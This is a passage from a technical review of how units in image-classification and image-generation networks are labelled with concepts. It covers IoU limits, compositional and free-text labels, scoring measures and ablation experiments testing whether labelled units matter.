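| The best match falls just short of the threshold | Compare its score with the scores that the same concept gets when its labels are shuffled among the pictures |
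| The unit mixes several concepts | Check whether pictures with only one of the concepts activate it, and whether anything in between does too |
| The unit is informative only together with others | Fit a combination of units to a concept with and without it, and compare the two on fresh pictures |
| The unit is dead, meaning that it never activates | Look for any activation on a large and varied set of pictures |

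The first and third reasons are the hardest to tell apart. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues found a filter that responds to wheels in pictures of cars, legs in pictures of cows and paws in pictures of cats. They suggest that it may respond to some pattern that people don't notice. It could be the place where an object meets the ground, since wheels, legs and paws all touch the ground. As with the torso filter, pictures without the named objects could help decide. If the filter also responded to table legs and lamp stands, that would suggest that the list lacks a word for what it detects.

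The fourth reason covers units like the one that counts against "dog". A new label wouldn't help with these units, because their activity doesn't indicate that the concept is present.

Dead units are an exception to the rule that every unit is on at 0.5% of positions. After a ReLU, a dead unit is zero everywhere, so no position exceeds its cut-off and its mask is empty. Any test for dead units depends on the pictures used, since a unit that is zero on photographs of rooms might respond to fish.

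### What the scoring rule cannot label

The threshold matters more for some concepts than for others, because IoU has a ceiling that depends on how common the concept is. Suppose a unit is on at a fraction *t* of all positions and a concept covers a fraction *p*. The area they share can't be larger than the smaller of the two, and the area that either covers can't be smaller than the larger. Therefore

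IoU ≤ min(*t*, *p*) / max(*t*, *p*).

Network Dissection sets *t*, the fraction of positions where a unit counts as active, to 0.005 and requires an IoU above 0.04. A concept that covers a fraction *p* of positions can therefore pass only if *p* is between 0.02% and 12.5%, because the IoU is at most *p*/0.005 when the concept covers fewer positions than the unit and at most 0.005/*p* when it covers more.

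If walls covered 20% of all positions, even a unit that was on only at walls would score 0.025 and stay unlabelled. A concept with only ten pictures, the fewest that Bau and colleagues allowed, would also fail, even if it filled all ten, because ten pictures make up only 0.016% of the 63,305 in Broden.

These limits are exact only if the score covers the whole dataset. Network Dissection scores a concept only on pictures that have labels of its category, and the unit may be on more or less often in those pictures than in the whole dataset. If it is on at 2.5% of positions in the pictures with texture labels, the limits for textures, measured within those pictures, are 0.1% and 62.5%. Ten pictures are also a larger share of a smaller set, so a rare concept may have a better chance of matching a unit than the whole-dataset figure suggests.

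The activation cut-off matters too. The 2020 version of Network Dissection used the top 1% of activations and the same 4% bar, which moves the whole-dataset limits to 0.04% and 25%. Some concepts could therefore gain or lose their only detector without any change in the network.

The ceiling can also decide which label a unit gets. Suppose water covers 5% of positions and swimming pools cover 0.4%. A unit is on at 0.5% of positions, all of them water and half of them swimming pools. "Water" scores 0.5/5 = 0.10, and "swimming pool" scores 0.25/(0.5 + 0.4 − 0.25) = 0.38. The unit is labeled "swimming pool", although half of the positions where it is on are rivers and lakes.

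### Formulas instead of single words

The label for unit 106 in a ResNet-18 seems too narrow. Network Dissection labels the unit "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, found that it responds to sports fields in general, except football fields. No word in the vocabulary covers that, but their method can build a label from several concepts joined by AND, OR and NOT. For unit 106, the formula includes a bullring, a pitch, several kinds of court and three baseball terms, and excludes football fields and railings. The IoU rises to 0.12 with three concepts and 0.17 with ten.

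There are too many formulas to try all of them, so Mu and Andreas use beam search. The search starts with the ten single concepts that best fit the unit and extends each with further concepts and operators. It scores the results by IoU, keeps the ten best and extends those, repeating until the formulas reach a set length. This is fast, but it can miss a good formula whose first pieces score badly on their own.

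The effect of the operators also depends on how the pictures are annotated. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* distinguishes positions that have one concept from positions that have several. AND NOT can remove a position only if both concepts are present there. Mu and Andreas found the label "(water OR river) AND NOT blue" for one unit, and such a label is possible only because a Broden pixel can be labelled both "water" and "blue".

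Mu and Andreas used 1,105 concepts to label all 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained to recognise places. The average IoU rose from 0.059 with single concepts to 0.099 with formulas that combined up to ten. They also inspected 128 randomly chosen units by hand and judged that 69% responded to a meaningful combination of concepts, while 31% responded to at least some unrelated things.

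Of the 88 meaningful units, 28 had formulas whose words look unrelated, although the pictures have something in common. For example, the unit with the formula "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" turned out to detect vertical rails. On this reading, 22% of the inspected units have a concept that the list lacks. This is fairly direct evidence for the fourth view, though it relies on people finding a theme in a set of pictures, which they do easily. The 31% of units that stayed mixed even with a richer vocabulary are evidence against the view as a complete explanation.

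Longer formulas also removed nearly all the duplicate labels. With single concepts, 42% of the labels belonged to just one unit. This rose to 97% with formulas of up to three concepts and 100% with up to ten. These are percentages of labels, not units. A single-concept label occurred 2.61 times on average, which implies about 196 different labels for the 512 units, so about 82 units (16%) had a label to themselves. Fifteen units shared the label "pool table". Mu and Andreas conclude that the units are much more specialised than they appear from single-concept labels.

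But long formulas become unique almost automatically. With 1,105 concepts and three ways to join them (AND, OR and AND NOT), there are over ten billion ways to write a formula of three concepts, though many are equivalent. Two units with the same function could easily get different formulas, because a difference of a few pixels may determine which concept comes third. Three units in the ResNet-18 got "sink OR toilet OR bathtub" and two others got "sink OR toilet OR countertop". All five could be detecting bathrooms, even though their formulas count as two different labels.

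The rise in IoU is also weaker evidence than it looks, because a search that allows longer formulas can still keep the best short one, so its best score can't fall. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) notes that longer formulas can raise IoU artificially.

So the 100% figure shows very little about how specialised the units are. A simple control would be to split the probe images in half and search for each unit's formula separately in each half. If the same unit gets two different formulas, a difference between two units' formulas doesn't show that the units differ. A more informative test would be whether a unit's formula predicts that unit's responses to new images better than it predicts the responses of other units with similar formulas.

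Mu and Andreas also found that a unit's IoU was positively correlated with the network's accuracy on the pictures where the unit was active (*r* = 0.31), and more strongly with longer formulas. A correlation of 0.31 accounts for only about 10% of the variation, and it doesn't show that the units cause the accuracy. Bathrooms, for example, may be easy to recognise and also full of annotated objects. In a language network that judges whether one sentence follows from another, the correlation was negative (−0.60), so a better match with human concepts doesn't always go with higher accuracy.

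### Labels in free text

Formulas are still limited to a fixed set of annotated concepts. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025) tries to loosen this restriction while still searching for the formula with the highest IoU. Bai, Iyer and colleagues (2024) use no fixed set in *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models*.

The Describe-and-Dissect method starts with the pictures that activate a unit most, including crops of the active regions. A captioning model describes each picture, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, a language model, summarises what the captions have in common as five candidate labels. An image generator then produces ten pictures for each candidate. The method favours the candidate whose pictures activate the unit most strongly and most resemble the original ones. In a large study, paid raters chose its description as the best more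 than twice as often as that of the best competing method.

The method can also give a unit several labels. It keeps the top candidates but drops any whose CLIP similarity to a better candidate is above 0.81. For one ResNet-50 unit, the labels covered polka dots, metal textures and their mainly black-and-white coloring. This is more informative than a single word, but the number of labels depends on the similarity threshold. With a lower threshold, more candidates would count as the same concept, and some units would look less mixed.

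Free-text labelling also hides units that would otherwise go unlabelled, because the method always produces a description. Bai and colleagues report that the method gives mixed or uninterpretable units a generic label such as "patterned items". If every unit gets a description, the share of labelled units is 100% by design, so it is more useful to measure how well each description predicts the unit's responses.

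Human descriptions aren't a fixed standard either. The MILANNOTATIONS collection has three for each unit, and Bai and colleagues found that the three often didn't match.

### Below the strongest activations

Describe-and-Dissect uses only the pictures that activate a unit most, as human raters usually do. In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng (2024) measured how much this leaves out. They switched off each channel of a ResNet-50 in turn and recorded how the network's accuracy and error changed on every picture in the ImageNet validation set. Then they added up the sizes of the changes, starting with the pictures that activated the channel most.

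| Pictures included | Share of the channel's total effect |
|---|---|
| Top 0.03% (15 pictures) | 0.26% |
| Top 0.2% (100 pictures) | 1.5% |
| Top 2% | 10% |
| Top 10% | 31% |
| Top 50% | 77% |

The top 100 pictures each have, on average, between seven and eight times the effect of an ordinary picture, but they are too few to account for much of the total. The measure probably overstates the importance of weak activations somewhat, because it adds up changes regardless of sign and so includes many tiny changes that may be little more than noise.

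Oikarinen and Weng therefore describe a unit over its whole range, as a weighted sum of concepts:

*s*(*x*) = Σᵢ *w*ᵢ · P(*c*ᵢ | *x*)

Here *s*(*x*) is the predicted activation on picture *x*, P(*c*ᵢ | *x*) is the probability that the picture shows concept *c*ᵢ, and *w*ᵢ is the concept's weight. The probabilities come from human labels or from SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP. A first fit on 70% of the pictures gives most concepts a weight of zero. The method then builds a short list of concepts, adding one at a time until the list has ten or the next would improve the prediction too little. The method keeps 20% of the pictures for testing.

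This is the reverse of Net2Vec, which writes a concept as a weighted sum of units.

The pictures that activate a unit most can leave out some of what it responds to, as with unit 136 in the ResNet-50's last group of layers. Its explanation begins with 2.78 × snowmobile, 2.60 × ski and 1.97 × sled, and pictures of snow and skiing activate it most. At lower activations, it responds to dog-like animals. Oikarinen and Weng describe these as two distinct roles, but they may be related, since one of the ImageNet classes is "dogsled". It would be difficult to test the unit on breeds whose training pictures contain no snow, but comparing its responses to the same breeds indoors and in snow could at least show whether the setting matters.

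Unit 140 responds to different kinds of bird at different levels. It has one concept if the vocabulary only includes "bird", and several if it lists species. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* finds a separate formula for each range of a unit's activations. Each extra range adds a label, so the number of labels is again partly the researcher's choice.

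### A vocabulary of two million concepts

If missing words were the main problem, a very large vocabulary should contain a label for almost every unit. Dalal, Rayan and colleagues (2024), in *On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods*, used a hierarchy of about two million classes from Wikipedia. They labelled the 64 units in a late layer of a ResNet50V2 they had trained to recognise ten types of scene.

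Their method is called concept induction. For each unit, it collects the pictures that activate the unit to at least 80% of its maximum (the positive set) and those that reach at most 20% (the negative set). A logical reasoning program then looks for a class, or a combination of classes, that fits the positive pictures but not the negative ones. It ranks the candidates by

coverage = (positives that fit + negatives that don't fit) / all pictures in the two sets.

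Unit 1 was labeled "cross walk". To test the labels, Dalal and colleagues collected new pictures by searching Google Images for each one. They considered a label confirmed if at least 80% of its pictures activated the unit at all. "Cross walk" was confirmed because 89% of its pictures activated unit 1. Of the 64 units, 20 had a confirmed label, with 19 distinct labels among them.

With two million classes, 44 units still had no confirmed label. But far fewer of those classes were usable, because the pictures were linked to the hierarchy only through the objects that people had annotated in them, and only where the names matched exactly. A property that nobody had annotated, such as vertical rails, would still be missing. The experiment shows that adding class names doesn't help much without annotations to go with them.

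The rule for confirming a label also ignores what else activates the unit, so a unit that was always active would pass the test for any label. A follow-up paper, *Error-margin Analysis for Hidden Neuron Activation Labels* (Dalal, Rayan and Hitzler, 2024), measured how often units respond to pictures without their concept. The unit for "central reservation", the strip that divides a road, was active on 96% of the pictures with one and 85% of the pictures without one. When the threshold was set at 40% of the unit's maximum activation, it was active on 20% of the pictures without one.

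They call this second figure the label's error margin. For the "buffet" unit, it is 12.4% at a threshold of 20% of the maximum. They take this to mean that "buffet" is wrong in at most about 12.4% of the cases where the unit is active above the threshold. That doesn't follow, because the share of wrong cases also depends on how common buffets are. Suppose 10 pictures in 1,000 show a buffet and all 10 activate the unit. If 12.4% of the other 990 pictures, or about 123, also activate it, "buffet" is wrong for 123 of 133 activations, or 92%.

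The margins also depend on which images are used. When Dalal and colleagues repeated the measurement on ADE20K, a collection of annotated scene images, many margins fell, but the margin for "buffet" rose to 25.8%.

Labels became more reliable when they required several related units to be active at once. The following figures are for "skyscraper" and count any activation above zero.

| Units that must all be active | Skyscraper pictures | Other pictures |
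|---|---|---|
| 22 | 99.4% | 54.9% |
| 22 and 63 | 96.9% | 36.4% |
| 22, 54 and 63 | 95.4% | 29.1% |
| 22, 26, 54 and 63 | 80.6% | 13.1% |

Units with the same label can therefore be useful together because they make different mistakes, although their mistakes overlap more than chance would predict. Unit 63 is active on 51.6% of the other pictures. If units 22 and 63 made mistakes independently, both would be active on about 28% of those pictures, but both are active on 36%. They may both respond to something broader than skyscrapers that the label doesn't cover, such as tall buildings or straight edges.

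### Scores that miss a wrong label

The rule used to confirm these labels is one of several common measures that can't detect certain errors. In the tests described earlier, Oikarinen and colleagues deleted half of a concept's labels or doubled them at random. A useful score should fall in both cases, because the altered label is either too narrow or too broad. The table shows how often the scores from seven of the 18 measures fell, averaged over experiments on vision and language models.

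| Measure | Fell when labels were deleted | Fell when labels were added |
|---|---|---|
| Share of active inputs that show the concept | 99% | 0% |
| Share of the concept's inputs that activate the unit | 46% | 100% |
| Accuracy | 24% | 70% |
| Inverse AUC (how often an input with the concept activates the unit more than one without it) | 53% | 100% |
| Difference in average activation with and without the concept | 60% | 99% |
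| IoU | 94% | 100% |
| Correlation | 99% | 100% |

Human raters estimate the first measure, which couldn't distinguish "pet" from "animal" in the toy case, when they check a unit's top pictures. Dalal and colleagues used the second measure to confirm labels, but it often fails to show that a label is too narrow, such as when it names only one of a mixed unit's concepts.

Most of the failures come from rare concepts. Suppose a concept appears in 5 of 10,000 pictures and a unit is active on exactly those 5. Doubling the number of labels by wrongly labeling 5 more pictures lowers IoU from 1 to 0.5. Accuracy falls only from 100% to 99.95%, because the unit and the labels still agree on the thousands of pictures where the unit is inactive and the concept is not labeled.

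Some measures that pass both tests work better than others. Oikarinen and colleagues also tried the measures on units whose correct label they knew, such as the output unit for a class. Correlation was best at ranking correct labels above incorrect ones, ahead of IoU. They suggest that IoU did worse because it first reduces each activation to on or off, which discards information. Some mismatches found with IoU might therefore disappear with a measure that uses the full activations.

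Even a good measure needs a standard for how large a difference must be to count. Wilam (2026), in *Calibrated concept profiles*, proposes one for reading concepts from neurons, though he has tested it only on a language model for Python code. He generates one set of inputs with the concept and a matched set without it, while everything else varies as it does in ordinary code. A neuron's score is the difference between its average activations on the two sets, divided by its normal spread. He then repeats this with newly generated inputs, and the difference between the two rounds shows how much of a score could be noise. He also shuffles the two sets together to see what score arises by chance.

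For vision, this would mean comparing pictures of dogs with similar scenes without dogs, then repeating the comparison with new pictures. If a unit's best label changed from "dog" to "cat", neither label would be reliable. Shuffling would also give each concept its own chance level, instead of the single threshold of 0.04 that large and rare concepts can hardly reach. The result would still depend on choices in the method. In the code model, a coarser measure of a neuron's normal spread picked out different neurons for the same concept.

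## Whether labelled units do the network's work

A label describes when a unit is active, not what the network does with the unit's output. A unit could match "snow" perfectly and still have no effect on the network's answers if every weight leading from it to the next layer were zero. To explain an answer, researchers need to know which units the network uses, and they usually find out by switching units off.

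The four views of the mismatch predict different effects from removing units. If training gives important concepts units of their own, removing the snow unit should harm recognition of ski resorts and similar places. If a concept lies in a combination of units, removing one unit should do little harm, but removing the whole group should do a lot. If units mix unrelated features, removing one should harm recognition of classes unrelated to each other. And if the label is a poor description of the unit, the harm should fall on classes that have something in common but that we wouldn't expect from the label.

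### Switching a unit off

In an ablation experiment, researchers replace a unit's activations with a constant, run the test pictures through the network again, and compare its outputs with the original ones. They have to choose the constant, how many units to ablate at once, and which score to compare.

The unit's activation is usually replaced with zero or with its average. Suppose a unit is at 0 in nine positions out of ten and at 10 in the tenth, so its average is 1. Setting it to zero removes the strong responses and changes nothing elsewhere. Setting it to 1 everywhere also removes the strong responses, but it adds weak evidence for the concept to every picture. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, compared the two in convolutional networks and found that the average did more damage, so they used zero. The choice is less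 obvious for a component that is rarely near zero, because later layers have not received that value in training.

The ablation experiments described here leave the remaining weights unchanged, because retraining would test whether the network can learn to do without the removed units, not whether it was using them. Bau and colleagues note that engineers who compress networks can remove many units and recover the accuracy by retraining. The original network may well have been using those units.

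### Class-selective units and overall accuracy

Morcos and colleagues asked whether units that respond mainly to one class matter more than units that respond to many. They averaged each unit's activation over the pictures of each class and computed

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_−max) / (μ_max + μ_−max),

where μ_max is the average for the class that activates the unit most and μ_−max is the average over all the other classes. The index is 0 for a unit that responds equally to every class and 1 for a unit that responds to only one.

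They then switched off units one at a time in three networks and measured how much the error on test pictures rose. In a small network for handwritten digits, the rank correlation between selectivity and importance was only 0.095. In an 11-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, it was −0.428, so more selective units tended to matter less. Most of the negative correlation came from the early layers, and the later layers showed no relationship. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, selective channels were no more important than the rest.

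Morcos and colleagues concluded that studying highly selective units to understand a network "may be misleading". Chen, Ding and colleagues also reported that interpretable units, by which they mean class-selective ones, are not critical to a network's accuracy on new pictures (*Understanding the Importance of Single Directions via Representative Substitution*, 2019).

Selectivity for a class differs from a match with a concept, and the index makes the two hard to compare. CIFAR-10 has four classes of vehicle. A unit that responds equally to all four and to nothing else has μ_max = 1 and μ_−max = 3/9, which gives a selectivity of 0.5. A unit that responds equally to 100 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes and to nothing else scores 0.82, although it responds to 25 times as many classes. Morcos and colleagues also say that they did not measure selectivity for features, so it is unclear whether their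 result extends to units for snow or wheels.

### One class at a time

Zhou, Sun, Bau and Torralba replied a few months later in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*. They agreed that removing any single unit barely changes overall accuracy, but they also measured accuracy for each class.

One unit in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained on 365 kinds of place responds to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23 percentage points and accuracy on bedrooms by 15. Removing a waterfall unit lowered accuracy on the "waterfall" class by 50 points. For more than half of the units in that layer, removal lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points.

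Both findings can hold because overall accuracy is an average across classes. Suppose a network has 1,000 equally common classes, and removing one unit lowers accuracy on a single class from 80% to 40%. Overall accuracy then falls by 40/1,000, or 0.04 points. Removing a less selective unit that lowers accuracy by one point on each of 100 classes reduces overall accuracy by 0.1 points. By overall accuracy, the second unit is more than twice as important, even though removing it has only a small effect on any one class.

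This explanation works better for ImageNet than for the smaller datasets. CIFAR-10 has only ten classes, so a loss of 40 points in one class would lower overall accuracy by 4 points, which is easy to see. Averaging therefore can't fully explain why selective units mattered so little in networks trained on the smaller datasets.

Looking for the worst-affected class can also mislead. Each place class had only 200 test pictures, so the largest of 365 changes will look impressive even if the changes are mostly due to chance. Zhou, Sun and colleagues checked for this by switching off random directions, using the same kind of rotation as in the test of AlexNet's axes. The damage to the worst-affected class was smaller than when they removed real units. Random directions are again an easy comparison to beat, but the result shows that the damage from removing units isn't just an effect of taking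 the maximum.

The classes hurt by removing a unit usually made sense given the pictures that activate it. For instance, one unit in the ImageNet version responds to trade signs on a white background, and removing it hurt "ambulance", "tow truck" and "pop bottle". From the class names alone, the unit would seem to mix unrelated things.

Concept scores also helped to predict which class removing a unit would harm most. Zhou, Sun and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the units of three AlexNets, using each unit's IoU with every Broden concept, and tested it on the units of two others. It predicted the right class out of 365 for 38.7% of units. Measures based directly on the classes did about equally well (38.3% and 38.1%). This is some of the best evidence that concept scores carry information about a unit's function, since the classifier was not trained on the networks used to test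 it. But it used all of a unit's concept scores, and a single top label contains much less information.

### Twenty units for a ski resort

In a 2020 study, Bau and colleagues extended the argument from single units to groups by removing units from the last convolutional layer of a VGG-16 trained on the same 365 kinds of place. The layer's 512 units matched 93 concepts: 51 objects, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. A chart in Bau's 2021 thesis, *Dissection of Deep Neural Networks*, shows up to about 13 units matching one concept.

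For each class, Bau and colleagues first switched off each unit separately and ranked the units by how much this lowered accuracy on that class in the training pictures. They then removed groups of units and measured accuracy on new pictures. Accuracy on a class meant how well the network told it apart from all the others, with the class and the others weighted equally, so guessing scores 50%.

The four most important units for "ski resort" detect snow, mountains, trees and houses. Removing these four cut accuracy on ski resorts from 81.4% to 64.0%.

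| Units removed | Ski resort against other places (chance 50%) | All 365 classes (chance 0.27%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 20 most important for ski resorts | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| The other 492 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The drop from 81.4% to 53.5% is larger than it sounds, because each figure averages the network's accuracy on ski resorts with its accuracy on other places. If the network rarely mistakes another place for a ski resort, the second accuracy is close to 100%, so the network recognises about 63% of ski resorts before losing the 20 units and only about 7% afterwards.

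The results were similar for other classes. Removing a class's 20 most important units reduced accuracy to 53.0% on average, close to chance, while removing the other 492 instead lowered accuracy by only 3.6 points on average.

The network uses many of the same units for different classes, so these 20 units are not just its ski resort units. Each of the 365 classes has a top 20, which makes 7,300 places shared among 512 units, so the average unit is in the top 20 for about 14 classes. Bau and colleagues found that different classes rely on different, overlapping combinations of units. Most of the important units were also positively correlated with their classes. This suggests that units whose activity counts against a concept, like the sheep unit in the dog example, are rarely among the most important for a class.

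These experiments are consistent with a middle position between single units and fully distributed codes. A class depends on about 4% of the layer's units, and the most important units for ski resorts have labels that people would expect. But a single unit contributes only part of the effect. The 20 units were chosen by their effect, not by their labels, so the averages over all classes don't directly show that classes depend on labelled units.

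Adversarial attacks provide another kind of evidence. They change a picture in ways that people can't see but that change the network's answer. When Bau and colleagues changed the answer for a ski resort to "bedroom", the snow, mountain, house and tree units became less active, and units for beds, sofas and people's heads became active where the picture showed none of these things. Across 1,000 attacked pictures, the units that changed most were the ones that ablation had identified as important for the original class or the false one. The attack method didn't use the ablation results, so it is a fairly independent check on them.

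Bau still calls such evidence from classifiers "circumstantial" in his thesis. Removing a unit for hats, for example, reduces accuracy on baseball fields and construction sites. Perhaps the network can no longer detect caps and helmets, but nobody can check this because its only output is the name of a place.

### Trees and doors in an image generator

An image generator makes this check possible because its output is a picture. Bau and colleagues used a generative adversarial network (GAN), which learns without labels to turn a list of random numbers into realistic pictures, in this case of church exteriors. They labelled each unit by comparing its activation map with the objects that a segmentation model marked in the finished picture.

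To choose units by label, the researchers ranked the 512 units of one layer by their IoU with "tree". They then switched off the top 20 and generated 10,000 pictures. The area covered by trees fell by 53.3%. Buildings stayed the same, and the generator filled in plausible walls and windows where a tree had hidden part of a church.

They also tried the reverse, forcing the 20 units that best matched "door" to a high value at a chosen position. This usually added a door when the position was on a building, especially on top of a window, and the door's size and style suited the building. Setting the same units to the same values on a tree or in the sky produced almost no doors.

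So the labels identified units that help to produce trees and doors, and the experiments are much stronger evidence of this than a high IoU. But nearly half the tree area remained without the 20 best tree units, so other units must contribute too. The door experiment shows that a unit's effect depends on the activity around it. In a similar generator for kitchens, one unit that matched windows correctly predicted whether a picture would contain a large window 78.2% of the time, yet the generator often produced large windows without activating it.

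It's uncertain how much of this carries over to classifiers. A unit in a generator is active before the picture exists, so a match between its activation map and the trees in the finished picture is some evidence that the unit helps to make them. A classifier starts with the picture, and one of its units can respond to trees without having any further effect.

### When units can replace each other

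Ablating one unit at a time has a serious weakness. For example, suppose a network answers "dog" if the total evidence is at least 1.

| Evidence from two units | Remove neither | Remove one | Remove both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 2, dog | 1, dog | 0, not dog |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 1, dog | 0.5, not dog | 0, not dog |

In the first row, the units are duplicates, and removing either one alone changes nothing. Someone who tested them separately would conclude that neither matters, although the answer depends entirely on the pair. Each unit in the second row supplies half as much evidence but looks essential. Ablating one unit at a time therefore understates the importance of concepts that several units can supply.

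This may help to explain the CIFAR-10 results that averaging over classes can't explain. According to *Selectivity considered harmful* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020), Amjad and colleagues (2018) found, as Morcos and colleagues had, that selective units were unimportant when removed one at a time. But removing them cumulatively suggested that they benefit the network. Selective units would show this pattern if other units could substitute for them.

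Drop-out, which made channels more alike in VGG-13, can also make single units less important. When Zhou, Sun and colleagues applied 50% drop-out to the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, removing any one unit did far less damage to the class it affected most. The layer also had far fewer units that matched concepts. Copies of labelled units would have kept their labels, so in this case the network did more than copy them.

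Removing several units together can reveal effects that removing one at a time misses. Zhou, Sun and colleagues removed units greedily, at each step choosing the unit whose removal would most reduce a class's remaining accuracy. Removing five units lowered a class's accuracy by about 28 points on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40, while removing random sets of the same size made a negligible difference. But a greedy search can still miss exact duplicates, because removing only one of a pair has no effect and so the search may never select either. Testing every pair would find them, but a layer of 512 units has 130,816 pairs and many more groups of three.

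The ranking that Bau and colleagues used can also miss duplicate units, but their second experiment partly addresses this. If recognising ski resorts had depended on a pair of duplicates, both units could have ranked low and ended up among the 492. Removing all 492 would then have left the network unable to recognise ski resorts, but it lowered accuracy by only 3.7 points. The 20 remaining units therefore seem to be nearly enough for most classes, even if the rest of the layer contains duplicates.

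Labels could make group tests more practical, because researchers wouldn't have to try thousands of pairs. They could remove all the units labelled "snow" from a classifier, then remove equally active units with other labels instead, and compare how much accuracy falls. The tree experiment did much the same in a generator. If the labels are informative, removing the snow units should reduce accuracy much more on ski resorts and glaciers than on kitchens.

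### Training networks without selective units

Ablation can show what a trained network relies on, but not whether it had to learn that way. Leavitt and Morcos tested this by changing the training objective:

loss = classification error − α · (average selectivity).

Training minimizes the loss, so a negative α pushes selectivity down and a positive α pushes it up. The average covers units in all convolutional layers. It uses the same selectivity index as the ablation study by Morcos and colleagues, apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

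In a ResNet-18 trained on Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, an α of −1 reduced average selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 and raised accuracy from 51.6% to 53.6%. At −3, selectivity fell to 0.12 and accuracy was about the same as in ordinary training. A ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10 lost only about 2% in accuracy when selectivity fell by a factor of 20. Increasing selectivity did much more harm. Even the smallest increase tested lowered the ResNet-18's accuracy significantly, and an α of 5 reduced it to about 25%.

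A network could avoid the penalty by rotating its axes, so that some combination of units was selective but no single unit was. Leavitt and Morcos checked for this by searching each layer for the direction with the highest class selectivity. Across the whole network, the selectivity of these directions also fell as the penalty grew, so selectivity hadn't merely moved from single units to combinations. But in the last two convolutional layers it stayed much the same at every penalty strength, so it may have moved there. Labelling studies of classifiers find most object detectors in late layers like these.

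These results show that a network can do well without class-selective units, but an ordinary network may still use the ones it has. Similarly, VGG-16 could rely on its snow units even if another network worked without any. Concept units can also be useful even if extra class selectivity does harm. A snow unit helps with several kinds of place, so a training objective that tied it to one of them would make it less useful for the others.

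Selectivity is also a central idea in brain research, where some regions respond mainly to faces, places, bodies or words. Dipani and Ratan Murty, in *Category-selectivity in ANNs differs systematically from human fMRI responses*, a 2026 conference abstract, argue that selectivity in networks differs systematically from selectivity in the brain. If so, the importance of face regions in the brain is only weak evidence that face units are important in a network. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, cite a related preprint by Dipani and Ratan Murty as further evidence that selectivity predicts importance poorly. Ratan Murty is also an author of the paper by Hu, Jiang and colleagues, so the citation isn't an independent endorsement.

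Prince, Alvarez and Konkle report evidence on the other side in *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions*. They studied networks that learn from photographs without category labels, and found units selective for faces, bodies, scenes and words. Removing these units impaired recognition selectively, with different deficits for different categories. This agrees with the ablations of place classifiers, in that selective units have specific effects, which can be easy to miss in a single overall score.

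### Units without a label

It wouldn't matter much that some units have no label if the labelled ones did all the important work. There is less evidence on whether they do, and at first sight it seems to conflict.

For each unit in VGG-16, Bau and colleagues counted the classes that had it among their four most important units. With 365 classes, the average is about three classes per unit. The units that were important for the most classes also matched concepts best, and those that were important for one class or none had lower IoU scores. This suggests that poorly labelled units are often less important.

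Zhou, Sun and colleagues found that removing AlexNet units with lower IoU scores tended to cause a larger drop in overall accuracy. Removing units with higher scores tended to cause a larger drop in accuracy on the worst-affected class, though this drop was less strongly linked to IoU than to class selectivity.

Both the networks and the measures differ. If removing a unit lowered accuracy on every class by 0.2 points, overall accuracy would fall by 0.2 points, as much as it did for the bed unit, without the unit being among the four most important for any class. Unlabelled units might contribute a lot in this way. They might support general distinctions that no object label describes, such as indoor versus outdoor, or adjust the evidence from other units.

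*Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) found some units that were important for most classes, some that were important for only a few, and some whose removal made no difference. The last group may include units that duplicate others as well as units the network doesn't use.

The size of a unit's weights may be a better guide to its importance than its label. In AlexNet, the sum of the absolute values of a unit's weights predicted the drop in accuracy, both overall and for the worst-affected class. But this doesn't hold for individual weights. In *Are the High-Weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?*, Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026) found that the largest 10% of weights overlapped with the most important 10% by about a quarter at most.

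A more direct experiment would remove all the unlabelled units from a layer, separately remove the same number of labelled units, and compare how much performance drops in each case, both overall and for each class. Researchers would have to repeat it at several IoU thresholds.

### The unit as a hypothesis

Hu and colleagues argue that researchers shouldn't assume the unit is the right thing to study. A method that examines single units can only find explanations in terms of single units, and one good result makes it easy to stop looking. They propose treating the choice of unit, group of units or direction as a hypothesis and testing it against the alternatives.

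They borrow several warnings from neuroscience. Researchers could still tell from activity in the prefrontal cortex what task an animal was doing after excluding all the individually selective neurons from the analysis. Much of the human visual system carries information about an object's category, but only some of that information predicts how people categorise the object. As with Net2Vec's weights, finding information doesn't show that it affects behaviour.

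Even an effect on behaviour can be misleading, because the rest of the system reacts to the damage. When researchers suddenly silence one brain region in zebra finches, the birds' song breaks down at once, but it recovers after permanent damage to the same region. In language models, later components can partly compensate for the loss of an attention head, by an amount that varies between inputs. If vision networks do the same, an ablation measures the unit's contribution minus whatever the later layers make up for.

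An experiment on mice shows why it helps to silence possible substitutes together. Before a mouse makes a planned movement, activity on both sides of its motor cortex predicts the movement. When researchers briefly silenced one side, its activity soon returned to normal, but when they silenced both, the activity didn't recover in time for the movement. Each side could therefore maintain the plan and restore it in the other. As in the two-unit example, silencing only one side would have made the plan seem less dependent on that region than it was.

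Researchers can remove a unit labelled "snow" and check whether a weighted sum of the remaining units still detects snow and whether the network still recognises ski resorts. If so, they can remove that combination as well. They can also start with a combination that detects snow and check whether one or two of its units would be enough. If removing the snow unit alone causes most of the drop in recognition, the unit is a good explanation of how the network recognises ski resorts. If recognition drops only when the whole combination is removed, the combination is the better explanation.

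## Whether replacement units restore one concept per unit

When a combination of units explains an answer better than any single unit, an obvious next step is to replace the network's units with better ones. Researchers have tried splitting mixed units into parts, grouping units that respond to the same thing, and training a second network to find new units.

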